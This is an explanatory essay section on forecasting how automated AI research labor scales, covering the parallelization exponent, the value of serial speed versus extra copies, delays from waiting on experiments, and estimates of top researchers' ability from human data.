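Forecasters usually represent the losses from duplicated and uncoordinated work with one number, the parallelization exponent λ. When a lab multiplies its researchers by k, effective labor rises by a factor of k^λ. At λ = 1 nothing is lost, and at λ = 0 the extra researchers add nothing.

| λ | Labor after doubling the researchers | Labor from 30 copies per researcher | Share of the naive 30 |
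|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 2.8 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 1.52 | 7.7 | 26% |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 12.8 | 43% |

These figures are multiples of the labor the original 1,000 researchers supplied. The 7.7 is equivalent to 7,700 human researchers only if each contributes as much as a member of the original staff did. A lab that hired 7,700 people would get less than 7.7 times the labor, because it would suffer the same kind of losses.

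Multiplying λ = 0.6 by the labor exponent α = 0.5 gives Davidson and Houlden's figure of 0.3 for the effect of extra parallel workers on the pace of progress.

### Where the values come from

Economists call the loss from adding researchers the "stepping on toes" effect. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates of it and found an average exponent of about 0.2. With that exponent, 30 copies do the work of only two researchers. Estimates were higher when a study measured research by labor, and lower when it covered only rich countries. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias. The 0.2 average may be too pessimistic for a single lab, because a lab can see its own results, while companies in the same country hide theirs from one another.

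Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* why the data rarely settle the question. They fit a version of the simple production function that replaces labor and compute with a single research input raised to the power λ. One of their datasets comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who paired US productivity from 1948 to 2014 with an estimate of the number of researchers. They calculated this estimate by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

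For their main estimate, Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ was 1 and used the data to find β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Erdil and colleagues estimated both exponents from the data, and their best fit for λ was 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, which is too imprecise to rule out 0.3, 2 or even zero. The estimate is imprecise because researchers and productivity both grew steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data hold about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. When growth is steady, the data can only identify the ratio of λ to β, which is about 0.25 here. A λ of 1 with a β of 4 would fit about as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 2. The ratio is enough to forecast whether progress will drive further progress, but converting AI researchers into effective research labor requires λ itself.

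Erdil and colleagues got a more precise estimate from Stockfish, a free chess engine whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. They used tests per day as the input and the fall in computing power needed for a given playing strength as the output, and estimated λ at 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. However, tests are closer to experiment compute than to researchers, and the developers may run more of them when improvements look near. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver, Erdil and colleagues had only one measured rate of progress each, so those results mostly reflect their starting assumptions. The central estimates ran from 1.3 to 2.1, and every 90% interval stretched from below 0.4 to above 5.

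This λ also differs from the one in the conversion. Research spending buys equipment as well as people, so an estimate based on spending covers both. In the production function used here, with λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, doubling both researchers and experiment compute multiplies the pace by 2^0.8. An economist would therefore estimate an exponent of 0.8 from spending, but 0.3 from changes in the number of researchers with compute held fixed. Anyone who takes λ from the economics literature should check which of these the study measured, because using the 0.3 as λ and then applying α counts the compute bottleneck twice.

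Evidence on software teams doesn't provide a usable exponent, though it should be more relevant. Brooks's law is a rule of thumb about late projects, where newcomers need training from the people who can least spare the time. Forecasters sometimes mention an exponent of 0.4 as a harsh value from software engineering, without saying which studies it comes from.

That leaves a lot of room for judgment, and forecasters have chosen different values for the exponent. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 used 0.7, Davidson and Houlden later used 0.6, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, all far above the meta-analysis's 0.2. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 in Davidson's 2023 model delayed its forecast by five years under the "Best Guess" settings. A reader who tried other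 settings got a delay of two or three years.

### Why the exponent may fall as the workforce grows

With a constant exponent, going from 30 researchers to 900 multiplies effective labor by the same factor as going from 30,000 to 900,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a constant exponent of 0.75 but notes that the next available task may become harder to run in parallel as the AI population grows.

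In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary companies and assume that the exponent falls as staff grows. Their numbers amount to an exponent of about 0.7 when staff rise fivefold, from 800 to 4,000, and 0.3 when staff rise another 50-fold, to 200,000, for an average of 0.42 over the full 250-fold rise. They chose the sizes of the two jumps so that the gains from extra staff would roughly match, and each jump multiplies labor by about three. They describe the penalty on the larger jump as fairly aggressive, so 0.3 is a deliberately cautious assumption. If the exponent changes at 4,000 staff, the example lab's 30 copies per researcher are equivalent to 4.8 researchers, compared with 7.7 at a constant exponent of 0.6.

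Trammell objects to using any power law, because even one with a very small exponent implies that a lab could reach any pace of progress by adding enough researchers. His counterexample is a robot factory where engineers are trying to make robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then use the results to look for more. Trammell concludes that there is a limit to how much research effort can be useful at any given time.

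The height of the ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and putting the results back together. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the ceiling for the robot factory, because engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's agent teams, in which several AI agents work on one project, are his example from AI. In his model, the scarcer of two things sets the useful amount of research:

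effective research inputs = the smaller of (raw research inputs, parallelization technology)

Suppose the example lab's tools can support the work of at most 10,000 researchers at human speed. Then 20,000 of its 30,000 copies add nothing, and with λ = 0.6 the workforce's labor is 4 times the original instead of 7.7. Better tools that doubled this limit would raise the multiple to 6 with the same number of copies.

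Trammell sees two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. First, experiments have serial depth, since some computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side but don't shorten each run. Second, researchers need to coordinate their thinking, because a million of them are useful only if they can make different plans and learn from each other's results.

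The ceiling can rise, and what happens after AI takes over AI research depends on how fast it does. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the ceiling never matters and the standard models are right. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

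A lab could assign surplus copies to build coordination tools, but Trammell replies that raising the ceiling is a research problem with the same limits as any other. He has no estimate of where the ceiling is or how fast it moves. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past, and if he is right, historical data can't show where the ceiling is. His argument is a good reason to distrust a constant exponent at very large numbers of researchers, but it doesn't give forecasters an alternative.

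### Shared weights and shared ideas

All the estimates so far are based on human researchers or on guesses about them. Copies of an AI model differ from people in ways that could raise or lower λ.

Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than human ones. A new copy starts with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) as the others, and the lab can give it the same context. It doesn't need years of education or an introduction to the codebase, and it can read every other copy's code and experiment logs. Copies also presumably won't leave to found competitors. Trammell thinks switching from people to machines could cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once.

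Copies that start from the same place tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins would have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge the problem and assume that the company in their scenario has solved it.

Even different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one leaderboard's questions, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even after the analysis controlled for those similarities. Copies of a single model would presumably share even more errors.

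When a lab uses copies to check a judgment, a formula from statistics shows how much correlated errors can reduce the benefit. If N equally reliable judges make errors with correlation ρ, averaging their answers removes as much noise as averaging the answers of N / (1 + (N−1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of just 0.1, 30 copies are equivalent to 7.7 independent judges, and 30,000 copies to just under ten. This is Amdahl's law again, with the correlation in place of the share of work that must be done in sequence. Looking for new ideas is different from averaging opinions, and ten good judges may be enough, but the formula shows that even a weak correlation can limit what copies add.

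Letting copies communicate can make their ideas more alike. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied agents generating ideas in groups and attributed the loss of variety to how the agents interacted, not to how well they played their assigned personas. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) summarizes evidence that variety disappears faster in densely connected groups and that AI agents tend to conform to majorities. A lab therefore faces a trade-off, because communication also prevents duplicated work.

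Shared records reduce repeated work, which is the simpler half of the problem. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) found that research agents propose things they have already tried, and that a memory covering the whole run reduces this repetition. *Agora* (2026) uses Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, to record failed approaches and open questions as well as successes, so that agents can choose work that adds to what exists. Such records stop copies from repeating each other's experiments, but they don't give a copy ideas that the others couldn't have had. Trammell expects labs to eventually get more varied ideas by training copies differently, and thinks AI teams could end up more varied than human ones.

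### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary the number of agents or compare a team with a single agent. Few measure λ directly, but some allow a rough calculation of it.

The cleanest measurement of duplication comes from *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), in which 1 to 32 AI judges looked for problems in the same material. The number of distinct problems grew with an exponent of about 0.69, so 32 judges found about 11 times as many as one. Each added judge contributed 4.7 new problems in small panels and 2.0 in panels of more than 16. The proposed explanation is that almost any judge notices the serious problems, while only large panels find the obscure ones. If research ideas follow a similar pattern, extra copies mostly add obscure ideas. Unlike researchers, the judges did not have to coordinate or wait for each other, which suggests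 that the exponent for real research is lower.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an organization. It trained a language model to work as a chief executive that hires up to eight copies of itself as specialists. The agents share files and a message board, and training rewards them for what the whole group achieves before a deadline. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the organization scored 39.0% and a single agent 23.8%. Most of the advantage came from using more tokens. A single agent allowed as many tokens as the organization recovered about four-fifths of the gain across the benchmarks, but it needed roughly three times as long to reach similar scores. If all nine agents were working, they did the work of about three, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5.

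Training made a large difference. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same organization without this training, each did worse on 12 of 16 benchmarks than it had alone. One of them had the same base model as the trained one. During training, agents began appointing team leads and reviewing each other's work more often. In Trammell's terms, the training improved parallelization technology while the number of agents stayed the same. On coding benchmarks, however, even the trained organization did no better than a single agent.

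Other comparisons also show that the result depends on the task and on how the team works together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets on six benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, agents working independently did 2% better than one agent, while a centrally managed team did 19% worse. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), 2 to 100 agents each held part of the information needed to solve a problem, and every model did worse as the number of agents grew. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 88% on a measure of partial correctness but fully solved only 62%, because the agents gathered the information and then failed to combine it. *Silo-Bench* is a harsh test, since a lab would normally let every copy read everything.

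Gains don't always shrink steadily as agents are added. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency per agent first rose with group size and fell only later, as coordination overhead grew, which means an exponent above 1 for small groups. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled groups from 10 agents to 20 on tasks where agents lost nothing by helping others. Total output from OpenAI's o3-mini rose 1.8-fold, an exponent of 0.86, although its efficiency score fell from 95% to 47%. Both changes are possible if the score compares output with what perfect cooperation would achieve, which seems to rise almost fourfold when the group doubles. GPT-5-mini's efficiency fell further, from 95% to 30%.

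Tests on AI research itself mostly use small teams. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents tried to improve a program that trains a small language model. They formed teams for architecture, training schedule and optimizer, and needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. Needing fewer experiments helps a lab that is short of experiment compute, but the comparison doesn't show how much labor the extra agents added.

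*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that progress levels off whether a lab runs one agent for longer or several in parallel. An agent's proposals become more conservative as its record of past attempts gets longer. Agents that shared progress and periodically discarded their history beat strong parallel teams by 10% on average across four tasks. This is in tension with the case for a complete shared memory. The best design probably keeps a record of results without making every agent read all of it.

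*AReaL-RSI* (2026) is consistent with this. Agents that shared their experience and had specialized roles wrote code for graphics chips that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than code from agents working independently, and in 1.3% to 33.9% less time than code from agents that shared experience but had no specialized roles. Since 33.9% is larger than any reduction against the independent agents, sharing without roles must have produced slower code than working independently in at least one of the seven comparisons.

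Incentives also affect whether agents share work, even when the agents are copies of the same model. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents improving a language model over several days. For almost 16 hours they read each other's files but took no models from one another. Then the operator told them that the team's joint submission was what counted, and they began to share. Of the 32 models they evaluated after hour 84, 28 built on training by all four agents.

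*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* and the other experiments don't support a single value of λ, but the research-like cases suggest that 0.5 to 0.7 is reasonable for small teams. Davidson and Houlden's 0.6 is in the middle of that range, so the example lab keeps it. The lab's 30 copies per researcher then count as 7.7.

The weak point is the extrapolation to 30,000 copies. In the performance formula from *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI research agents, progress depends on the logarithm of the number of agents, N. In the simplest version, where progress is proportional to log(N+1), going from one agent to 30 multiplies progress by 5, but going from 30 to 900 only doubles it. The exponent on the number of agents therefore drops from 0.47 to 0.20. *AIRA_2* chose a formula with diminishing returns before fitting it, so the fit is not independent evidence for them. The formula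 still shows how badly an exponent estimated from a small team could mislead.

Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI ran a much larger group, of around 10,000 agents at once, that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that a lab can get useful work out of a group that size, but estimating the exponent would also require a run with fewer agents, such as 1,000, on the same problem. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time.

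## Converting serial speed into labor

After the discount for working in parallel, the example lab's 30 copies per researcher count as 7.7 researchers. Each copy also thinks 30 times as fast as the person it replaced, and estimates usually apply no discount to this speed. A researcher working 30 times as fast does two and a half years of work in a month, in the same order, with each experiment building on the last. Nobody has to divide up the work, and no second team repeats it. Effective labor therefore rises by a factor of 7.7 × 30, or about 231, to the equivalent of 231,000 average researchers. That is roughly a quarter of 900,000, the figure without the parallel discount.

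In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) uses the term "serial causal depth" to mean room for events to happen one after another, which a fast thinker has more of. For example, nobody could invent the transistor until someone had discovered electricity. He points out that Intel didn't hire twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast, and infers that the company expected its best discoveries to depend on earlier ones. He also thinks an extra decade does far more for science than extra scientists do, because progress from 1970 to 2010 doesn't look much faster to him than progress from 1930 to 1970, despite the growth in the number of scientists.

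That last comparison is his impression of fields mostly outside his own. He acknowledges that the same pattern would appear if problems were just getting harder. His argument is a good reason to rank speed above number, but it doesn't show how much more valuable speed is.

Research labor could even grow slightly more than proportionally with speed. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland note that people get less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week because they lose time starting up and switching between tasks. They suspect that 50 years of working time may likewise produce more than 50 times as much as one year, though they expect this effect to be smaller.

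### Three meanings of speed

"Thirty times as fast" can refer to tokens per second, to the time needed to finish a task, or to hours worked per week.

Tokens per second is the easiest part of serial speed to measure. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading lab's AI researchers will generate 230 tokens per second in early 2027 and 430 by the end of the year. If a second of human thought equals 13 tokens, those rates are 18 and 33 times human speed. A model that needs three times as many tokens to do the same thinking would run at 6 and 11 times human speed.

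Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this problem by defining speed in terms of task time. Their "superhuman coder" is an AI system that completes AI research coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's best coder takes, regardless of how fast it writes. Task time is therefore the better measure for converting speed into labor, but the forecaster still has to check whose time is the baseline. If the best coder is twice as fast as the average one, 30 times the best coder's speed is 60 times the average coder's.

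Hours worked can hide inside either figure. Without the factor of three for working around the clock, Greenblatt and Lifland's 50-fold speed is only about 17-fold. Over a week, 168 hours against 40 would give a factor of 4.2 instead of three. Longer hours are real serial labor, since the same copy simply keeps going, but they should enter the calculation once:

serial speed = (tokens per second / tokens per human-second) × (hours worked / human hours worked)

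A copy that writes 200 tokens a second, and uses 20 tokens to do what a person does in a second, is 10 times as fast as a person while both are working. If it also works three times as many hours, its serial speed is 30. If the example lab's figure of 30 excludes the longer hours, the serial speed would be 90.

### Why the same lab can come out at 15 or 7.7

Davidson and Houlden apply both the labor exponent (α = 0.5) and the parallelization exponent (λ = 0.6) to the extra copies, but only α to speed:

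- 30 times the copies multiplies the pace by 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 30^0.3, or 2.8.
- 30 times the speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5.

Together they make software progress about 15 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how the lab divides its 900-fold increase in thinking between running more copies and running them faster.

| Copies per researcher | Speed of each copy | Effective labor | Pace of progress |
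|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 59 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 231 | 15 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 30 |

A chip produces fewer tokens in total when it runs a few fast copies than when it runs many slower ones. The table leaves this out, but a later step covers it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reach similar numbers by a different method. They reason that a researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would cut their speed to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they thought frontier research depends more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. A 30-fold speedup then yields about 7 times the research labor (30 × 22%). With the poll's own 60%, the same method would give about 14 times. They estimated that 30 times the copies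 would yield 3 times the labor, after brainstorming what the extra researchers could usefully do. Both estimates are rough, but they agree with Davidson and Houlden's finding that speed is worth about twice as much as copies.

Elsewhere in their paper, however, Davidson and Houlden write the general equation differently. In the notation used here, it is:

g = (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(−β)

The parallelization exponent now applies to all research input, including speed and experiment compute. With L = 900 and the other inputs unchanged, the pace rises by a factor of 900^0.3, or 7.7. (The lab's 30 copies also counted as 7.7 researchers, but only because 900 is 30 squared.) Moving one exponent cuts the speed-up in half, and the change is easy to miss because both equations use the same letters and values.

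When λ applies only to copies, the loss comes from splitting work among researchers working at the same time. Applying λ to everything implies that the loss comes from doing a lot of research in a short period, even if one person does it all in sequence.

A thought experiment supports applying λ to copies alone. Suppose the lab's researchers think 30 times as fast and its chips run experiments 30 times as fast. The lab would do the same work in a thirtieth of the time, so progress should be 30 times as fast. With λ on copies alone, the formula gives 30^0.5 × 30^0.5 = 30. With λ on everything, it gives 30^0.6, or 7.7. The lower figure makes sense only if the lab also depends on something that hasn't sped up, such as discoveries at other labs or feedback from customers.

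The two equations can still agree, but speed must be converted into an equivalent number of copies before it goes into the general one. Davidson and Houlden use the general equation to simulate what happens after the initial speed-up, where they measure improvements in AI by the number of extra copies that would help as much. In that unit, 30 times the speed equals about 290 times the copies, because 290^0.6 is 30. Labor is then 30 × 290, or 8,700, and 8,700^0.3 is 15 again.

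Davidson and Houlden start their simulations from a median speed-up of 8. This is close to 7.7, but for an unrelated reason. They lowered their estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have made many of the easy improvements before full automation.

### Waiting for results

The calculation so far assumes that a copy can always use its speed. But experiments take calendar time, and the serial depth that Trammell describes limits how far extra chips can shorten them. Greenblatt and Lifland raise this limit for their automated company, which fits 50 years of working time into one calendar year. A training run that would take five calendar years on 50,000 chips would need 2.5 million chips to finish in five of the company's working years, or a tenth of a calendar year, which is possible only if the work divides that well.

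Suppose a researcher spends eight hours designing an experiment, writing the code and studying the previous result. They start a 16-hour run in the evening and read the outcome the next morning. A copy at 30 times human speed does the eight hours of work in 16 minutes, then waits 16 hours. It completes a cycle in 16 hours and 16 minutes instead of 24 hours, so it is only 1.5 times as fast. In general:

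speed-up = 1 / (w + (1−w)/s)

Here s is serial speed and w is the fraction of the original research cycle that goes to waiting, which is two-thirds in this example. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with waiting in place of the work that can't run in parallel. The fraction has to be a share of calendar time, because the experiment ran while the researcher slept and so took up none of their working hours.

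| Share of the cycle spent waiting | Speed-up at 30 times human speed | Speed-up at unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 50 |
| 15% | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 67% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A wait of 15% gives about the same result as Davidson and Houlden's 30^0.5, which is about 5.5. If the wait in the lab's projects is longer than that and nothing else about them changes, 5.5 is too high. The two approaches also diverge at higher speeds. Copies at 900 times human speed would make progress 30 times as fast under the power law, but at most 6.7 times as fast with a 15% wait.

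Applying both discounts in full would count some of the same loss twice. The labor exponent allows for a shortage of computing power and w allows for delay, but part of the delay is caused by the lab's shortage of chips. A speed measured on whole tasks, including their experiments, also already includes the waiting. The formula works best as a check on the power law.

The waiting formula depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changes. Kwa's method gives a larger gain from a partial speed-up. In his example, researchers spend half their time coding, AI lets them produce eight times as much code, and the other half of the job doesn't speed up. He combines the two halves with a Cobb-Douglas formula and gets 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the output, compared with 1.8 under the waiting formula. The results differ because Kwa assumes that people can use plentiful code to make up for less of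 everything else, which the waiting formula rules out.

### How long experiments take

There is little public evidence on how long research experiments take. To illustrate a typical month, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe each team doing one small training run a week, with much smaller runs in between to test and debug code. The weekly figure is not a measurement. They add that even medium-sized experiments commonly run overnight unattended.

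*Pseudocode for the model*, a set of undated draft notes for a simulation of AI progress, divides each experiment into design, programming, running time and analysis. As AI improves, every stage gets faster except the running time, which the lab can reduce only through better monitoring. The simulation draws the length of each stage from assumed distributions, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate w. Simulated teams pick the experiment with the most expected benefit per week of their own work. This rule ignores running time, which the notes describe as a flaw. The rule would have to change when labor gets fast, because running time should matter most for a copy that does a week's work in a few hours.

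A lab can partly choose how long a training run takes. In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, where better algorithms have made training cheaper, training a model about as good as GPT-4 takes around 15,000 H100-hours. That is about a week on 100 chips, or 15 hours on 1,000 chips if the work divides perfectly.

Yudkowsky suggests an indirect way to judge whether faster thinking would speed up research, which is to check whether the equipment sits idle. A laboratory that closes at night must be limited mainly by its researchers' thinking, since researchers who didn't sleep would speed it up. Astronomers schedule every minute on a telescope, so doubling their thinking speed might not speed up their work. By this test AI research looks more like astronomy, because labs give idle chips to another team's experiments. But chips are expensive enough that a lab would keep them busy even if faster thinking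 helped a great deal, so busy chips show only that computing power is scarce.

Researchers' own estimates combine these factors. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked five AI researchers how much sooner they would have finished a past project of a month or more with abundant AI labor working 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden report that the researchers' estimates for AI progress as a whole, with 30 copies of everyone working at that speed, ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. They double this to 10 for software progress, assuming that software accounts for half of all progress. Five people's guesses aren't conclusive, but the researchers evidently expected experiments to delay even a very fast workforce.

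### Ways to wait less

A lab with fast researchers would reorganize its work around the wait. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how much this would help once AI has made coding about 100 times as fast.

Moving computing power between projects helps most, by an estimated factor of 1.5 to 3. The estimate assumes that a company's best team normally gets 20% of the chips. Giving that team all the chips today would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With near-instant coding, the team could go five times as fast. But the other teams would have to stop in the meantime, and extra chips eventually stop shortening a run.

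Smaller experiments add a factor of 1.2 to 2. The gain is limited because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the lab still has to test its best ideas at scale. A lab could also do more of the work that needs little computing power at any model size, such as theory and the software that lets a model use tools.

More planning per run gives another factor of 1.2 to 2. Copies can check every experiment for bugs before it starts, watch it in real time and stop it once the answer is clear. Designing experiments that test several things at once gives a further factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Yudkowsky pictures fast thinkers as a civilization with a slow internet connection, which would draw every possible inference from the data it had. But once a copy has found the bugs and chosen the most informative test, more thought adds little until the result comes in.

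These factors multiply to 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10, after a small deduction for blind spots the copies may share. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5. The lower end of the range deserves serious consideration because multiplying separate factors may overestimate the total. When they extend the same method to AI that also chooses the experiments, they get a speed-up of 417, which they consider too high, while their other two methods give about 25. Similarly, the interviewed researchers' estimates for separate sources of speed-up multiplied to 14, compared with 5 when they estimated the total directly.

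A copy can also work on other projects while it waits. The copy with 16 minutes of work and a 16-hour run could keep about 60 projects going and finish 90 experiments a day, but it would need 90 times the experiment compute of the person it replaced. *Pseudocode for the model* limits each team to three experiments at a time. Under that limit the copy would finish 4.4 experiments a day, compared with 1.5 on a single project and 90 with no limit.

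Working on several projects at once also loses part of the benefit of speed. The copy starts each new experiment before it knows the others' results, so it works like many slower researchers in parallel, and the discount for parallel work applies again. If the example lab could use its copies' speed only in this way, it would in effect have 900 human-speed copies per researcher, and progress would be 7.7 times as fast rather than 15 times.

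## Setting a value for top ability from human data

So far, each copy in the example lab has been as able as the person it replaced. A forecaster who instead expects every copy to match the lab's best researcher has to decide how much better that researcher is than the rest. Forecasters usually estimate this from differences among people. They assume a distribution of ability, choose a percentile to represent "the best", and calculate the ratio of ability at that percentile to the median.

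### From a spread to a ratio

The usual choice of shape is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve. Each standard deviation then multiplies ability by a fixed factor, so:

top / median = e^(zσ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of log ability, and z is the number of standard deviations between the median and the chosen percentile. For the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best of 1,000 people, z is 3.09.

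The AI Futures Model of December 2025 puts the 99.9th percentile of research taste at 3.7 times the median. That percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation of log taste is σ = ln 3.7 / 3.09 = 0.42, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by e^0.42, or 1.53.

| Position | Standard deviations above the median | Taste relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
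| Best in 10 | 1.28 | 1.7 |
| Best in 100 | 2.33 | 2.7 |
| Best in 1,000 | 3.09 | 3.7 |
| Best in 10,000 | 3.72 | 4.8 |
| Best in a million | 4.75 | 7.5 |

AI Futures Project defines the ratio as the value a top researcher gets from each experiment they select, divided by the value a median researcher gets. It acknowledges that data support only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The 3.7 figure is closer to a guess. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) note in *TasteVal* that forecasters had relied on expert judgment for such numbers before their test.

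A small survey gave a similar figure. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median of the eight answers was 6.25, compared with the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed beforehand. For experiment selection alone, the median was 3.25. These answers are about the pace of research, so they already include the effect of limited computing power.

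Answers from eight friends are weak evidence for a forecast, and the question didn't specify the size of the group that "the best" came from. If the respondents meant the best of 100 colleagues, their figure of 3.25 times the median implies a σ of 0.51, and the best of 1,000 would be 4.8 times the median. Another survey, of 12 people, offers some support for the lognormal shape, because their answers implied about the same gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top.

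### The lab's average and its hiring

A lab's mean taste is higher than its median, so replacing all its staff with copies of the best researcher would multiply average taste by less than the full 3.7. The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times the median, a factor of 1.09 here, so the gain would be 3.7 / 1.09, or 3.4. The AI Futures Model averages researchers' taste in this way, which gives the best person in a lab of 1,000 a thousandth of the influence, although in practice labs let their best people choose directions for everyone else.

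Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for that. They assume that a real lab already gets half of the possible benefit from its best people, so they cut 6.25 to its square root, 2.5. The same adjustment would cut 3.7 to 1.9. For the example lab, one assumption about the spread gives a gain of either 1.9 or 3.4, depending on how much the best people already steer the work. The lower figure seems closer to how labs operate.

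Selective hiring also matters, because a forecaster who applies a ratio from the whole field to a lab's own staff will overstate the gain. Suppose the ratio of 3.7 describes the whole field and a lab hires only from the field's top tenth. The lab's median researcher is then at the field's 95th percentile and its best in 1,000 is at the 99.99th, so the ratio inside the lab is only 2.4. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a frontier company has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times.

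### Publication counts and multiplied skills

Records of scientific output show far larger gaps. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, Alfred Lotka (1926) counted the publications of 6,891 chemists and 1,325 physicists. The number of people with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², so about 60% had published only one. If Lotka's law held exactly, the top 0.1% would each have at least 600 papers, while the median author would have one.

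The figure of 600 is not a sound ratio of abilities, because Lotka's count included people who published once and left research, and it gave a short note the same weight as a landmark paper. Weighting all papers equally could bias the ratio in either direction, since some prolific authors write mostly minor papers and others write the important ones.

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley studied the publications and patents of researchers at laboratories including Los Alamos and Brookhaven. Some researchers published at least 50 times as fast as others, and the distribution of rates was approximately lognormal.

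He explained the shape by supposing that a paper requires several skills whose effects multiply. He listed eight, including finding a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and profiting from criticism. Someone who is 50% better at all eight produces 1.5^8, or about 26 times as much. If the skills are independent, few people will be that much better at every one, but modest differences still compound. If each skill has a σ of 0.15, so that one standard deviation raises output by 16%, the eight combine to a σ of √8 × 0.15 = 0.42, which happens to match the spread in the AI Futures Model.

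Shockley's explanation also suggests caution about AI systems, because their skills are often uneven. A copy that is ten times as good as a person at one of the eight skills, a tenth as good at another and equal at the other six would be no better overall.

Output also reflects luck. Suppose the most productive person in 1,000 publishes 30 times as much as the median, and half the variance in log output comes from luck. The most able person in 1,000 is then about 11 times as able as the median. The person with the highest output, whom a lab would probably choose to copy, is likely to be only about 5.5 times as able as the median, because luck also helped them reach the top. Differences in resources inflate the output ratio further. With a labor exponent of 0.5, a researcher who gets four times the experiment compute of an equally able colleague makes progress twice as fast.

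### Programmers

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. The best-known number comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant, 1968), in which the slowest of 12 experienced programmers took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug a program. This result is one origin of the "10x programmer" idea.

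Lutz Prechelt (1999) disputed the figure in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading*. The figure mixed results from people working at a live terminal with results from people waiting for a computer to return results in batches. It also compared the slowest individual with the fastest, and the gap between them grows as more people are tested. Prechelt used a much larger collection of experiments to compare the median of the slowest quarter with the median of the fastest quarter. The ratio was typically 2 to 3, and rarely above 4.

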